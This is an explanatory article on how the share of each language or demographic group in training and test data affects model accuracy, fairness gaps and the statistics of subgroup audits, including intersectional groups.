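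Whisper did much worse on Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean than the trend predicts. These languages have their own scripts and are only distantly related to the European languages that dominate the data, so the model may learn less about them from the rest of the data. Its method of splitting text into pieces may also work poorly for them.

OpenAI's own experiment shows that the trend may not predict how much a language would gain from more data. The developers trained a medium-sized model on fractions of the dataset, which presumably left each language's share about the same.

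| Total hours of training data | Word error rate, English | Word error rate, many languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

Increasing the training data 16-fold, from 3,405 to 54,486 hours, cut the multilingual error rate by 61%, more than the 50% the trend predicts. A further 12.5-fold increase cut it by 20%, compared with a predicted 47%. A larger model or longer training might have gained more from the last increase. But the error rate fell substantially while each language's share of the data stayed roughly constant, so share alone can't explain error rates.

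Software also identifies the language of each recording, and it can get it wrong. Whisper's training data seemed to include 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, more than for French or Spanish, yet the model translated Welsh badly. Most of those recordings were English, mislabeled as Welsh. Across languages, the amount of translation data explained only 24% of the variation in translation quality.

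Later work found a looser relation for speech recognition as well. In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained 13 speech models on public data in 150 languages. Hours of training data per language accounted for only about half of the variation in error across 102 languages. Languages whose spelling follows their sound, such as Spanish and Italian, often had lower error rates than English and French even though they had less data, which contradicts the ranking version of the hypothesis.

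Enlarging the model from one billion to nine billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) cut the average error rate from 59% to 45% for the 50 languages with the least data (under 35 hours each), although no language's share of the data changed. More audio from the same sources soon stopped helping some languages, including Korean, Polish and Dutch. They improved again when the team added 180,000 hours from a new source. This made the data both larger and more varied, but the earlier plateau suggests that much of the improvement came from the variety.

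### Is it a language's share or its amount of text?

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Each prediction is a classification with tens of thousands of possible answers. Researchers usually report the loss, which is lower when the model gives the right token a higher probability.

*Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (2024) proposes something close to a pure share rule, in which the loss on a family of languages depends only on that family's share of the training text. When the share of Germanic text varied, the loss on Romance languages stayed about the same. However, when the total amount of text is fixed, a family's share determines how much text it has, so the rule could also be stated in terms of amount.

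Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a language's share of the data from the effect of its amount in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on text in 30 languages. In one set of runs, they kept the total at 100 billion tokens, so adding English meant removing text in other languages. The average loss on the other languages hardly changed until English reached about 40% of the data, then rose. In the other set, they kept 90 billion tokens of non-English text and added English on top. The other languages' combined share fell from 100% to 40%, but their average loss barely changed.

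This controlled experiment is good evidence that the amount of text matters and that the share, over this range, does not. But the result is an average over many languages, so performance could have dropped for a language with very little text without changing the average much.

Another of the team's experiments shows that the amount of data in a language doesn't by itself determine how well a model performs in it. English always made up 40 billion of the 100 billion tokens, while the mix of other languages varied. With 25 other languages in their natural proportions, the model scored 50.1% on English tests. When the team raised the shares of the smaller languages, the score was 43.2%. Foroutan and colleagues think English had benefited from large related languages such as German and French. They may be right, but the loss on English text was almost identical in the two cases (2.678 and 2.675),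 so the higher score isn't obviously due to the model learning English better.

### How languages help and hinder each other

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) used 774 training runs to test how well different formulas predict a model's loss on a language. They measured the fit with R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| What the formula counts | R² overall | R² on the largest models | R² on new language mixes |
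|---|---|---|---|
| The language's own text | 0.70 | −0.75 | 0.64 |
| Own text and all other text | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Own text, three selected languages separately, and the rest | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

For the largest models, a formula that counted only a language's own text made worse predictions than guessing the average. Predictions for a new mix improved most when the formula treated the main accompanying languages separately, so it matters which other languages are in the mix. *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (2025) and *ShapleyLaw* (2026) also describe formulas that predict loss well by including languages' effects on one another. These results weaken the 2024 claim that a language family's own share is enough to predict its loss.

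Longpre and colleagues measured this help directly by training one model on a single language and another on an equal mix of two, then comparing how much text each needed to reach the same loss. Suppose a model trained only on Catalan needs 42 billion tokens. If a model trained on half Catalan and half Spanish needs 84 billion, it has also read 42 billion tokens of Catalan, so the Spanish made no difference and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the Spanish replaced a quarter of the Catalan, and the score is (84 − 63)/42, or 0.5. A negative score means that the second language hindered learning the first.

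The average score was −0.23 for language pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. A second language usually slowed learning, but less so when the model could reuse the same letters and pieces of words. Closely related languages such as Swedish and Norwegian helped each other. English was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 languages. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another did not predict how much it was helped in return. The team measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

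Their formula also distinguishes a language's share of the data from its amount of text. According to the formula, covering four times as many languages with no loss of performance requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. The model would then do as well as before on each original language, even though that language would have a quarter of its former share and 32% less text.

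Foroutan and colleagues found little or no drop in performance from adding languages, even with 400 of them, as long as each kept its natural share of the data. Performance dropped when they raised the share of the smallest languages, whose text tends to be noisier. Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share, which may be why they found a clearer drop. They also found that the drop shrinks as models grow. It may be smaller still in the leading commercial models, which have far more parameters than the largest models they tested, at 8 billion.

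These figures describe pretraining, and later training can weaken the effect of the data mix. In the search models of *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026), the share of English data made a clear difference after pretraining but only a small one after fine-tuning.

### What balancing women and men changes

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed the mix of people in web data and retrained CLIP, training over 150 models in all, so their results are more than correlational. They used software to guess from images and captions whether a person appeared to be a man or a woman. Their algorithm then dropped about 10% of the image-caption pairs so that women and men appeared equally often and neither was associated with particular occupations. This method is similar to the joint balancing that Schrouff and colleagues studied, but applied to web-scale data.

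One test measured whether the model leaned towards "man" or "woman" on 8,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures. The model should give both the same probability when a picture contains no evidence of either. Balancing the training data reduced the lean, but training on more of the original data did not. The last tenth of training strongly influenced the lean, so a developer could correct most of it by fine-tuning on balanced data, and could undo the correction just as easily.

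Links between sex and occupation were harder to remove. They weakened gradually with more training on balanced data, whether that training came early or late. The team also showed a newer type of model, trained on 10 billion examples, one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given job. For the most lopsided job, the gap between how often the model chose the man and the woman fell from 38.8 points to 29.9 on one set of faces and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a set of everyday scenes, so most of the link remained. The model may relearn it through other objects, for instance if it associates machines with men and cockpits with machines.

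Balancing did not significantly change the models' overall accuracy at telling men from women. The gap in accuracy between the sexes could still have changed, so this is weak evidence about the parity version. The models classified objects slightly better on average, because balancing had removed pictures of people and left relatively more pictures of the things that ImageNet tests. They got worse at matching pictures to captions, because those tests contain many people. In the newer model, trained on better-filtered data, balancing did not hurt either task.

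### One curve for every community

Developers plan large models with scaling laws, formulas that predict how performance improves with more data, computing power or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls them "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees". Scaling laws usually describe one score pooled across all groups, which can rise while the model gets worse for a small group.

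In *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, Diaz and Madaio (2023) question whether one score can mean the same thing to everyone. Any score reflects the people whose data went into the test. As a system reaches more people, that data covers more communities, which may disagree about what a good answer is, just as people from different groups often disagree about whether a comment is toxic. A classifier can then become steadily more accurate by one community's labels and less accurate by another's, and the chance of such a conflict grows with the number of communities.

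The argument fits a product with a growing user base better than a laboratory study, where the test set usually stays the same while the training set grows. It is also mostly conceptual. Results for rare languages and cultural diversity show that scarce groups have often gained from scale, but those studies used one fixed measure for everyone, so they can't test the point about conflicting standards.

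Even with a fixed measure, performance can get worse for some groups as the training data grows. When the OWLS team added more speech in every language, performance improved for most languages but fell for some, including Cantonese, probably because of interference from Chinese. The team could see this because it had drawn a separate curve for each language. Diaz and Madaio recommend doing the same for communities in general, though this is harder for communities nobody has listed in advance.

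## What does a group's share of the test set change?

The mix of groups in a test set affects a model's pooled score and how precisely a developer can measure its accuracy on each group. Once a model is trained, changing the mix does not change its expected accuracy on any one group, provided that the people added are typical of their group. The mix can change how well people are served only by affecting which model the developer chooses to release.

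### The pooled score is a weighted average

If t_g is group g's share of the test set and a_g is the model's accuracy on that group, then

aggregate accuracy = Σ_g t_g × a_g.

Suppose a model is right about 98% of the majority and 60% of a minority. If the minority supplies 5% of the test cases, the model scores 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60%, or 96.1%. With equal shares, the same model scores 79%. Its accuracy on the minority is 60% either way, whereas the test-set version of the hypothesis predicts that it would rise with the minority's share. (Searching a gallery of faces is the exception.)

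A high pooled score can therefore hide very poor performance on a small group. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues point out in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2023) that a classifier with a 1% test error might be wrong about every member of some minority. In Gender Shades, Microsoft's classifier was 93.7% accurate overall but 79.2% accurate for darker-skinned women. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) gives two alternatives to the pooled figure: the accuracy on the worst-served group and the plain average of the groups' accuracies. In the earlier example, these are 60% and 79%.

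Researchers often balance the test set on purpose. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) uses test sets balanced by sex or age to isolate the effect of the training data, and acknowledges that predicting performance in the real population would need a test set that resembles it. Reporting each group's accuracy can serve both purposes, because anyone can then calculate the pooled accuracy for any mix of groups. For example, at a clinic where the minority makes up 20% of patients, the model above would have a pooled accuracy of 90.4%.

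The formula works for accuracy because accuracy is an average over people. For the false negative rate, the weights are each group's share of the sick patients, not of all patients. The formula doesn't work for the AUC, which is calculated from pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. If two groups each supply half of the sick and half of the healthy patients, half of the pairs contain patients from different groups. If the model gives everyone in one group higher scores, the pooled AUC can be lower than the AUC for either group alone.

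### How many test cases does a group need?

An accuracy measured on n cases has a 95% margin of error of roughly

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

For a given measured accuracy, the margin of error depends on the number of cases from the group. A group with a 5% share has 50 cases in a test set of 1,000 people and 1,000 cases in a test set of 20,000. If its measured accuracy is 60%, the margin is about 14 percentage points in the smaller test set and 3 points in the larger one.

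The accuracy gap between two groups is harder to measure than the accuracy of one group. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on one group and 85% accurate on another. A test set with 950 people from the first group and 50 from the second would show a statistically significant gap only about one time in six. With 500 people from each, it would show one about two times in three. An auditor who finds "no significant difference" for a small group may have tested too few people from that group.

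*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) is a company's evaluation of its own software for approving medical treatment in advance. It calculates statistical power, the probability that a test would detect a gap of a given size between groups. The company concludes there is no meaningful gap only if the power is at least 80%, and otherwise calls the result inconclusive.

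Some measures use only part of a group's test data. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, by Glocker, Jones and colleagues, uses a test set from CheXpert with 2,746 scans of Black patients. Radiologists had found nothing wrong in only 312 of them. The model correctly cleared 84% of those, with a 95% interval from 80% to 88%. White patients had 2,509 scans without findings, and their interval ran from 77% to 80%.

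Copying scans does not solve the problem. The team built a balanced test set by drawing scans repeatedly from the original one, which narrowed the interval for Black patients to between 80% and 82% without adding any patients. The interval probably narrowed because the calculation treats copies of a scan as separate cases.

### Choosing between models

Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on a validation set, a separate group of labelled examples that often comes from the same collection as the test set. Suppose they are choosing between the model above and another that is 97% accurate on the majority and 75% accurate on the minority. If the minority makes up 5% of the validation set, the first model scores higher, 96.1% to 95.9%. With equal shares, the second scores higher, 86% to 79%. The choice changes when the minority's share passes 6.25%,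 so a small change in the validation set could raise accuracy on the minority by 15 points with no change in the training data.

Experiments confirm that how developers choose between versions of a model can matter this much. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares seven training methods on four datasets, with 50 combinations of settings for each. When the researchers chose the version with the best validation accuracy on the worst-served group, ordinary training gave that group an average test accuracy of 73.5%. Choosing by average accuracy instead lowered that group's accuracy by 15.6 points. Across the seven methods, the drop ranged from 10.4 to 24.4 points.

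However, their groups are combinations of an attribute and a label, and some are tiny. For example, blond men make up less than 1% of the celebrity photographs. A model can do badly on blond men because blond hair is rare in the data, regardless of the share of men.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) helps to separate the two causes. It compares several rules for deciding when to stop training. For each rule, the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the worst-served group lost compared with stopping at the best moment for that group.

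| Rule for choosing when to stop | Average of six datasets | CheXpert chest X-rays | MIMIC chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 | 30.9 | 5.1 |
| Highest overall AUC | 8.4 | 10.4 | 6.6 |
| Highest accuracy on the worse-served label | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The last rule avoids most of the loss without using any information about group membership, so much of the loss from choosing by overall accuracy comes from rare labels rather than rare groups. The 30.9-point loss is an average over widely varying results, with a standard deviation of 24.9 points.

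In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained over 7,000 models on ten collections of medical images, with groups defined only by age, sex, race or skin type, and compared three ways of choosing among the models. Choosing models by their AUC for the worst-served group gave that group significantly better results than choosing by overall AUC, with an average rank of about 1.5 out of three against 2.5, and did not significantly reduce overall AUC. The improvement was fairly consistent, but ranks don't measure its size. None of the specialised bias-reduction methods they tested was significantly better than ordinary training.

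*Joint Fairness Model with Applications to Risk Predictions for Under-represented Populations* (2021) tests choosing models' settings by averaging each group's score with equal weight. This is closer to balancing the validation set than choosing for the worst-served group is. In simulated data, equal weighting generally worked better than scoring everyone together.

The drawback of giving a small group more weight is that its score is less precise. Suppose 20 models are all 60% accurate on a group and make independent errors. The best of them will score about 73% by luck with 50 validation cases from the group, and about 63% with 1,000. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) suggests that this happened when researchers chose a separate model for each ethnic group. The model for the small Hispanic group seems to have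 scored better during selection than on later data, and the combined system did worse than a single model for everyone.

### Thresholds and shared benchmarks

The mix of people can also influence where a developer sets the threshold. Glocker and colleagues set theirs so that the model would wrongly report "no finding" for 20% of all scans that did show something. In the MIMIC collection, the rate was 19% for white patients and 25% for Black patients. White patients supplied 77% of the scans, so their rate was close to the target. If white and Black patients had each supplied half of the scans with findings, the same threshold would have given an overall rate of 22%. To get back to 20%, the developer would have had to make the model report "no finding" less often, and it would have missed less disease in both groups.

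Skewed benchmarks might have a similar effect on a whole field, if developers compete to improve scores that depend mostly on one group. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) compared 98 image classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet with their accuracy on photographs of household objects from different parts of the world. On one collection, DollarStreet, as ImageNet accuracy rose, accuracy improved almost twice as fast on European photographs as on African ones. The accuracy gap between the two regions was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest.

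This is only weak evidence that competition on a skewed benchmark widens gaps. On a second collection, GeoDE, the two regions improved at similar rates. Many of the models were trained on ImageNet, so a shortage of African images in training could explain the result just as well. And a model that recognises few objects anywhere has little room for a gap between regions, so some widening is likely as models improve from a low starting point. But retraining the last layer of one model on DollarStreet cut its largest gap between regions from 17.1 points to 5.5, so the African photographs were not simply too hard.

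A better test would change the mix of groups in a popular benchmark and see what developers do. The closest real case is the Gender Shades audit. Companies later improved most on the subgroup that the audit had singled out, but much else changed at the same time.

### Swapping the training sets

If a skewed training set causes a gap, training the model on a different collection should change the gap. Glocker and colleagues trained one network on CheXpert and another on MIMIC, then tested both networks on both sets of test scans. Black patients supplied 7% of the training scans in CheXpert and 18% in MIMIC. The proportion of scans with no finding also differed, at 9% and 31%.

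The table shows how often each network wrongly reported "no finding", and how often it detected fluid around the lungs when it was present.

| Tested on | Trained on | Wrong "no finding", white patients | Wrong "no finding", Black patients | Fluid detected, white patients | Fluid detected, Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 77% | 71% |
| CheXpert | MIMIC | 20% | 23% | 74% | 69% |
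| MIMIC | MIMIC | 19% | 25% | 84% | 79% |
| MIMIC | CheXpert | 19% | 25% | 82% | 75% |

The gaps hardly depended on the training set. For wrong reports of "no finding", they were identical, although one training set had more than twice the share of Black patients. The team concluded that the gaps might come from the make-up of the test sets rather than from bias in the models.

To check this, they resampled the test scans so that the racial groups were equal in size and had similar ages and rates of each disease. The rate of wrong "no finding" reports for Black patients fell from 23% to 20% in CheXpert and from 25% to 21% in MIMIC, close to the rates for white patients. But the gap in detecting fluid remained. Of the patients with fluid in the resampled CheXpert test set, the network detected it in 78% of white patients and 72% of Black patients.

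The resampling changed which members of each group were in the test set as well as the groups' shares, so this result doesn't clearly support the test-set version of the hypothesis. Black patients in CheXpert were five to eight years younger on average than white and Asian patients, and the network tended to associate youth with healthy lungs. The age difference could therefore lead the network to label too many sick Black patients as healthy, whatever their share of the test set. Equalising the groups may also have moved the common threshold slightly.

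The results of the swap are good evidence that raising Black patients' share of the training data from 7% to 18% did not remove these gaps. The training data may still have contributed to them, because White patients were more than three quarters of both training sets, and any labelling mistakes common to both collections would affect both networks.

A higher error rate of one kind also did not always mean that a network was worse for a group. In MIMIC, the network wrongly cleared a larger share of sick patients among Black patients than among white ones, but it also correctly cleared a larger share of healthy ones, 80% against 75%. Subtracting the wrong rate from the correct rate gives about 55 points for both groups, so the network distinguished healthy patients from sick ones about equally well in each. A larger share of sick Black patients would still have gone without treatment.

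Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, show that a measured gap between groups can depend greatly on which members are tested. On the Adult income data, they matched similar women and men, who made up a fifth of the test set. Among these people, the gap between women and men in the detection of high earners was 3 points. In a differently chosen two thirds of the test set, it was 26 points. The small gap does not show that the model is fair, because people with a close match of the other sex may be unlike most of the people the model will be used on.

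### When separate scores for each group mislead

Disaggregated evaluation reports performance separately for each subgroup, which avoids the problem of the pooled score. But Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that unequal subgroup scores don't reliably indicate a flawed model, nor equal scores a fair one. Their argument applies even with unlimited data, because they consider models that make the best possible predictions from the available information.

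A classifier's error rate can differ between groups even when the data accurately represent the population, because the groups themselves differ. Suppose a disease affects 5% of younger people and 70% of older people, and a model's only input is age. Its best rule is to predict "healthy" for the young and "sick" for the old, which is wrong for 5% of the young and 30% of the old. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B are young, the error rate is 10% for A and 25% for B. The model makes the same prediction for everyone of the same age, and no change in either group's share of the training data would close the gap.

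Accuracy can also differ between groups because a disease is more common in one of them. Suppose a disease looks the same on X-rays of groups A and B, and a model detects 80% of cases and correctly clears 95% of healthy people. If 10% of A and 40% of B have the disease, the model is 93.5% accurate on A and 89% accurate on B. The gap disappears when sick people are compared with sick people and healthy people with healthy people, but only if the model doesn't use a person's group. When an unrecorded cause affects the groups differently, matching people by recorded features or diagnosis is generally not enough to explain the gap.

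The second difficulty is selection bias, where the way people enter the data makes the sample unrepresentative. Suppose 10% of each group has a disease, and a hospital examines everyone in group A. From group B, it examines all the sick people but only a third of the healthy ones. In the hospital's data, 25% of group B has the disease, so a model trained on this data will overestimate the risk for B. An audit using the same hospital's records would find those estimates correct.

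If the hospital had instead examined a third of group B regardless of health, B's share of the data would still be small, but the disease rate would be right. A small share makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The bias in the first case comes from selecting people by both group and health, and an auditor can't detect it without knowing how the hospital selected them.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend combining disaggregated evaluation with what they call controlled evaluation. The auditor chooses a variable that might explain the gap, based on knowledge of what causes what, and gives people in the whole population different weights so that this variable has the same distribution as in the group of interest. The auditor then calculates

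T = performance on the group − performance on the reweighted population.

In the age example, suppose A and B each make up half of the population. The overall error rate is 17.5%, and B's is 25%. Reweighting the population so that 80% of people are old raises the overall error rate to 25%, so T is zero and age explains the whole difference. Anterior used similar reasoning in its evaluation. Some medical guidelines led to more errors than others, so the company compared demographic groups after adjusting for the guideline that applied to each case.

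The team tested the method on simulated data, where the results generally matched the theory, and on two tasks using US census records. When the task was to predict who earns over $50,000, differences in recorded features explained a good part of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups. These differences generally did not explain the gaps when the task was to predict who has public health insurance. For that task, giving the model a person's race or ethnicity improved its predictions for nearly every group.

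Controlled evaluation can also lead an auditor to overlook a flaw in the model. Suppose the training data in the age example had included too few older people, so the model's error rate for older people is 45% in both groups instead of 30%. The error rates for B and for the reweighted population are now both 37%, and T is still zero. An auditor might attribute the whole difference between the groups to age, although more training data from older people would have reduced it.

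## Why are gaps at intersections so easy to miss?

Five Black women sued General Motors over layoffs. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and it laid off workers by seniority during a recession, so every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job. The district court ruled for General Motors without a trial. General Motors had hired white women before 1964, which the court took as a sign that the company did not discriminate by sex, and the judge thought any complaint about race belonged in a separate lawsuit that included Black men. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) examined this case and two others, and introduced the term "intersectionality" for disadvantages that neither race nor sex explains alone.

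Buolamwini recounts another case, in which two Black women proved racial discrimination but their employer managed to exclude Black men from the back pay. An audit of a classifier can repeat the mistake in the General Motors case if it checks sex and race only separately.

### One attribute at a time

Suppose a developer tests a model on equal numbers of people from four groups.

| | Darker-skinned | Lighter-skinned | All |
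|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Men | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| All | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The model is 80% accurate on women, men, darker-skinned people and lighter-skinned people, so auditing it by sex alone or by skin type alone would show no gap. But it misclassifies 40% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned women.

The smaller a group is, the less its error rate affects any pooled score that includes it. If darker-skinned women are a fifth of the women tested, a model could be wrong about all of them and still be 80% accurate on women overall.

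Audits that check one attribute at a time understate a gap more often than they miss it entirely. In her thesis, Buolamwini considered requiring at least 80% accuracy for every group. Microsoft's classifier passed easily for women (89%) and for darker-skinned people (90%), but barely passed for darker-skinned women (80.4%).

When two attributes each raise the error rate, their combined effect can also be larger than the sum of their separate effects. In Gender Shades, Microsoft's classifier made more errors on darker-skinned men and on lighter-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Adding those two increases gives an error rate of about 8% for darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was about 21%. For Face++, the sum is about 6% and the actual rate was 34.5%. For the Adience classifier, the actual rate was lower than the sum, at 37% compared with 58%.

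### Auditing every combination

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), Kearns, Neel and colleagues describe a classifier that approves all Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are equally large, it approves half of each sex and half of each race. They call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It can happen without bad intentions. They found similar violations after applying standard learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common methods for making classifiers fairer often satisfied the fairness test for each attribute alone but left substantial gaps at intersections.

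An obvious remedy is to check every subgroup, but this can't mean every possible set of people. The people a classifier gets wrong are themselves a set, and its accuracy on them is zero. Kearns and colleagues therefore have the auditor fix a family of groups in advance, such as all combinations of certain attributes. For each group g in the family, the classifier must satisfy

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ,

where α(g) is the group's fraction of the population, β(g) is the difference between the group's approval rate and the overall rate, and γ is the tolerance. A version for false positive rates works the same way.

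Finding a group that a classifier treats differently is provably about as hard as a well-known learning problem, which is to find a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions from protected attributes better than chance. If the classifier treats some group differently, knowing who belongs to that group helps to predict its decisions. Conversely, any rule that predicts the decisions better than chance picks out a group that the classifier treats differently. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always find such a rule, even among simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

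This result is about the worst case, but ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to audit classifiers on crime data with 18 protected attributes. They then trained classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across every group that a weighted sum of those attributes could define.

However, their definition does little to protect very small groups, because it multiplies each gap by the group's size. They included this factor because nobody can estimate a tiny group's rate precisely. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, object that with a tolerance of 0.01, a model could get every prediction wrong for any group below 1% of the population and still pass.

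The factor can also discourage data collection. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate on a group that makes up 1% of the test data. The accuracy gap times the group's share is 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.007, so the model passes. If the developer collects more test cases and the group's share rises to 2%, the product becomes 0.014 and the model fails, even though it works as well for the group as before.

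### How quickly the numbers run out

In her thesis, Buolamwini estimates how many photographs a worldwide benchmark for face analysis would need. Nine age bands, six Fitzpatrick skin types and two genders make 108 groups, so 500 people in each would require 54,000 photographs. She reduces this to 32,000 by merging the three skin types that cover white skin and dropping the age band for young children, whose sex is hard to tell from their faces.

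Other attributes multiply the count further. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, before they consider age. A test set with 500 people in each group would need about 1.3 million people.

Even these totals assume that a developer can recruit equal numbers from every group. A random sample must be large enough to include enough people from the rarest group. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, drew a test set of 5,000 patients from US hospital records of people with diabetes. It included 2,689 women. Of these, 620 were over 80, and 6 of those 620 were Hispanic. At that rate, a sample would need about 417,000 patients to include 500 Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the test set by sex,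 four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories produced 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients.

Auditors usually leave such groups out or merge them into "other", which makes any gap at the intersection impossible to see.

### Borrowing information from related groups

An alternative is to combine a small group's own results with evidence from other groups. The simplest version, empirical Bayes, pulls each group's measured accuracy towards the average:

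estimate = m + w × (z − m), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Here z is the group's measured accuracy, m is the average across groups, and n is the number of people tested from the group. The constant σ² measures how much results vary from person to person, and τ² measures how much the groups' true accuracies differ. The auditor estimates τ² by comparing the spread of the groups' measured accuracies with the spread chance alone would produce.

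Suppose average accuracy is 85%, the groups' true accuracies typically differ from it by about five points, and a model classifies 6 of 10 people in one group correctly. The weight w is then about 0.16, and the estimate for that group is 81%. If the model had classified 600 of 1,000 people correctly, w would be 0.95 and the estimate about 61%.

Herlihy and colleagues propose a more flexible method, structured regression, which also uses what groups have in common:

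1. Calculate each group's measured performance in the usual way.
2. Describe each group with indicators for its separate attributes ("Hispanic", "female", "over 80") and another for the exact combination. Other features can be added, such as the group's average number of earlier hospital stays.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the measured performance from these features, giving more weight to larger groups.
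4. Penalise large coefficients, so that the model uses a feature only if it improves the fit enough. Cross-validation, which repeatedly hides part of the data and tries to predict it, sets the strength of the penalty.

The regression reproduces each group's measured score if there is no penalty, and gives every group the same estimate if the penalty is very strong. With a penalty between these extremes, the estimate for Hispanic women over 80 draws on results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80.

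To test the method, Herlihy and colleagues treated about 74,000 hospital admissions as the whole population and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. Estimates from structured regression and empirical Bayes were much closer to the true values than scores calculated separately for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression also gave confidence intervals up to 20% narrower, and they still contained the true value about as often as they should.

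These methods reduce the typical error across groups by accepting some bias, and the bias is worst for unusual groups. If the true accuracy in the ten-person example is 60%, an estimate of 81% hides most of the problem. The four-group table at the start of this section is an even harder case, because the separate indicators for sex and skin type would predict 80% for everyone. Only the indicators for exact combinations could reveal the gap, and the penalty would tend to shrink their effects when there are few people in each group.

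To test whether two disadvantages merely add up, researchers can compare regressions with and without a term for their combination. Herlihy and colleagues did this for five commercial speech recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers. Black men had the highest error rates, followed by Black women, white men and white women. When the team treated the recordings as independent, race and sex seemed to interact. But once the team averaged each speaker's results, separate effects of race and sex were enough to explain the data. An interaction could still exist, but 105 people were too few to establish it.

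### Tests that adjust to a group's size

Many audits flag a group if its measured gap exceeds a fixed threshold, such as ten percentage points, whether the group has ten people or 10,000. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether chance could plausibly explain the gap. The paper mainly covers gaps in favourable decisions, such as predictions of a high income, but the same approach works for error rates.

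Their procedure counts favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a standard large-sample test. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test, which starts with every possible set of proportions equally likely and updates those probabilities using the four counts. A computer draws many sets of proportions from the updated distribution and calculates the gap for each. If zero lies outside the middle 95% of those gaps, the auditor flags the group.

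The method also gives the smallest group in which an auditor could detect a gap. If 30% of the population receive unfavourable decisions, the test flags a group of ten only if at least six of its members receive them. If half the population receive them, at least nine of the ten must. If 90% do, the test can't flag a group of fewer than 35 people, even if all of them receive unfavourable decisions.

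On income and reoffending data, the fixed threshold flagged some small groups in about half of the random splits into training and test sets, while the new test gave the same result each time. In a large group, the test detected a gap that the threshold had missed. But consistency has limited value when the test always finds no significant difference because the group is too small. In a very large group, a statistically significant gap may be too small to matter.

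Himmelreich and colleagues show that whether a model is accepted can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a model must be at least 70% accurate for every group, and it correctly classifies 16 of the 20 people tested from one group. Their "optimist" accepts the model unless the data show that it falls short, while their "pessimist" rejects it unless the data show that it meets the standard. The one-sided margin of error is about 15 points, so the model's true accuracy could be below 70%, and the optimist accepts it while the pessimist rejects it. If the model were correct for 160 of 200 people, the margin would be smaller and both would accept it. The pessimist's rule therefore gives developers a reason to test the model on more people from small groups. Under the optimist's rule, they can benefit from testing it on only a few.

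### False alarms

Testing many groups produces false alarms even when a model works equally well for all of them. With 108 groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, an auditor should expect about five. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 99.6%. With 2,592 groups, the expected number is about 130.

A common solution is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. For each group, the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as bad if the model met the standard for that group, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. To limit the expected share to 10% when testing 108 groups, the auditor finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most k × 0.1/108 and flags the groups ranked 1 through k. Cherian and Candès use this procedure in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*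 (2023), arguing that an audit can tolerate a few false flags because they do less harm than false certificates of good performance.

But the procedure also makes the auditor miss more real gaps, especially in small groups. Suppose a model should be 85% accurate but is right about only 13 of 20 people in one group. The p-value is about 0.02, low enough to flag the group if it were the only one tested. With 108 groups, the procedure would flag it only if at least 23 others had p-values about as low.

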